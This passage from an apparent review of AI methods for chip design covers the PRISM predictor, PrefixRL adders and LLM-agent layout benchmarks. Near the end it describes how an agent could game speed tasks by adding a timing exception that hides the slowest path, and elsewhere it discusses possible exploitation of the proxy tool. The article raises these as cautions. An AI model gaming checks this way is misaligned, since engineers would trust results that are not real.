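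PRISM's predictor only has to rank rewrites. Abdollahi and colleagues collected about 11,000 Verilog modules, made several variants of each and synthesised them all with Design Compiler. They trained the predictor on pairs of variants to pick the one with the better combined change in area, power and delay. During a search, the five trained models score every candidate that passes simulation, and Design Compiler synthesises ten of them per round.

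This comes closer to the right test, because the candidates the predictor selects then go through real synthesis. With the same number of synthesis runs, choosing candidates at random after simulation reached 0.72 on the normalised scale, compared with 0.98 for the full system. So the predictor helps find designs that score well after synthesis. But Abdollahi and colleagues don't report how accurately it ranked the selected designs, and they describe no retraining on them. They also routed none of the winners, so every stage of the system leads to the same synthesis score.

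On average, PRISM reduced delay by 20.6 per cent, area by 23.6 per cent and power by 25.1 per cent with a 45-nanometre library. Some of the results look wrong. A Johnson counter is little more than a row of flip-flops that pass a bit along, and its area fell to exactly a quarter of the original, from 340.48 to 85.12 square micrometres. Removing three quarters of the flip-flops would have this effect, and a short test might not reveal the loss. The new 16-bit adder covers 32.91 square micrometres, less than the 34.05 of the benchmark's original 8-bit adder. A fixed-point subtractor shrank by 96 per cent and is smaller than PRISM's 8-bit adder.

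PRISM checks function only by simulation on the supplied tests, so these circuits may have lost part of their function. An equivalence check would show whether they have. A better predictor wouldn't help, because Design Compiler would correctly measure a circuit that does less work.

### PrefixRL and synthesis in the loop

*PrefixRL*, an older project from Nvidia, moved from a proxy that took little compute to one that took more, and its results carried over fairly well. It trained a neural network to design prefix adders by adding and deleting nodes in the carry network. One version used analytical scores, and its adders were worse than some older ones after physical synthesis. Those scores gave every node an area of 1 and a delay of 1 plus half its fan-out, so they couldn't show which networks would benefit from resized gates and added buffers.

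The main version therefore ran physical synthesis during training. For each network, the open-source tool OpenPhySyn optimised real gates for four target delays, and the reward was the improvement in area and delay. This took about 36 seconds for a 64-bit adder, and training needed 500,000 steps. The team spread the work over 192 processes and reused stored results, which cut training time from an estimated 44 days to about 5.

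At equal delay, the resulting adders needed up to 16.0 per cent less area than the older designs at 32 bits and up to 30.2 per cent less at 64 bits. The tool that trained the program also produced these results, so the program might have been exploiting that tool's errors.

The team then synthesised seven of the best adders with a commercial tool and an 8-nanometre industrial library, neither of which had been used in training. The adders had lower area and delay than the classical Sklansky design and the commercial tool's own adders at every target delay except the shortest. A gain that came only from quirks of OpenPhySyn would probably have disappeared when both the tool and the library changed.

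This may be a case of successful transfer, except at the shortest delay, which matters most to a search for speed. *PrefixRL* also has no routed results, so the comparison doesn't show how the wires affected the ranking.

According to Nvidia, its Hopper graphics chip contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. These circuits must have passed the company's checks for a commercial product, but we can't tell from this how much faster or smaller they are after routing than the alternatives would have been.

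### Agents that run the layout tools

A language model can also work on the layout directly, so synthesis is no longer used to judge its changes. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* tests this with PostEDA-Bench, a set of 145 tasks. In 75 of them, the agent gets a circuit that misses a target for speed, power or area. It can change tool settings, timing constraints or RTL code and run the full OpenROAD flow to see the result. In the other 70, it has to repair layout shapes that break the factory's rules. The researchers tested nine models, with five runs per task.

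| Task | Best success rate | System |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one target for speed, power or area | 64.6% | Gemma 4 31B |
| Meet two or three targets together | 20.0% | Qwen3.5 122B with ORFS-Agent |
| Repair artificial rule violations | 95.0% | Claude Opus 5 |
| Repair violations left by real layout runs | 54.7% | Claude Opus 5 |

When several targets applied, agents often improved on the one they had missed but did worse on another. Speed targets that required changes to the circuit's structure were also hard, and the three systems with published results for these targets succeeded in only 8 to 20 per cent of runs.

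Some agents rarely used the layout tools. Claude Opus 5 averaged 14 file-reading steps and 1.33 layout runs per task and reached none of the single speed targets. Gemma 4 averaged about 5 file-reading steps and 2 layout runs. More feedback helped with the hardest tasks. Doubling Gemma 4's limit from 16 to 32 actions raised its success rate on combined targets from 11 to about 28 per cent.

A structured search over settings had mixed effects. ORFS-Agent raised Qwen3.5 122B's result on combined targets from 4 to 20 per cent but lowered Gemma 4's from 11 to 1.5 per cent. Both models used the same search method, so the researchers attribute Gemma 4's drop to the settings it selected to vary.

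To check whether successful rule repairs had damaged the circuits, the researchers also compared the connections and devices before and after 648 successful repairs by three models. They found no changes. The speed tasks have weaker protection because the agent can edit the timing constraints. To succeed, it must reach the target figures and, where a suitable test exists, pass a simulation. It could do both by adding a timing exception that excludes the slowest path from the analysis. A search that uses such an agent should therefore lock the constraint file.

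*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a longer job with commercial tools. They had to take PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, from RTL code through synthesis and layout to a final round of repairs, for two timing targets. The study compared three agent designs and four language models, and scored them on the final design, the stages completed and the cost.

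Specialised instructions helped the agents understand single steps better but didn't ensure that they finished the whole flow. Agents that made similar progress differed by a factor of up to 141 in Token ROI, which relates design quality to running time and cost. Many layout failures came from commands that work only in certain versions or modes of a tool.

Failed runs also matter in two-stage selection. When a script routes 20 designs overnight, some runs may stop halfway. The script should record those designs as unmeasured and run them again, because if it reads a missing delay as zero, it will rank the failed design as the fastest.
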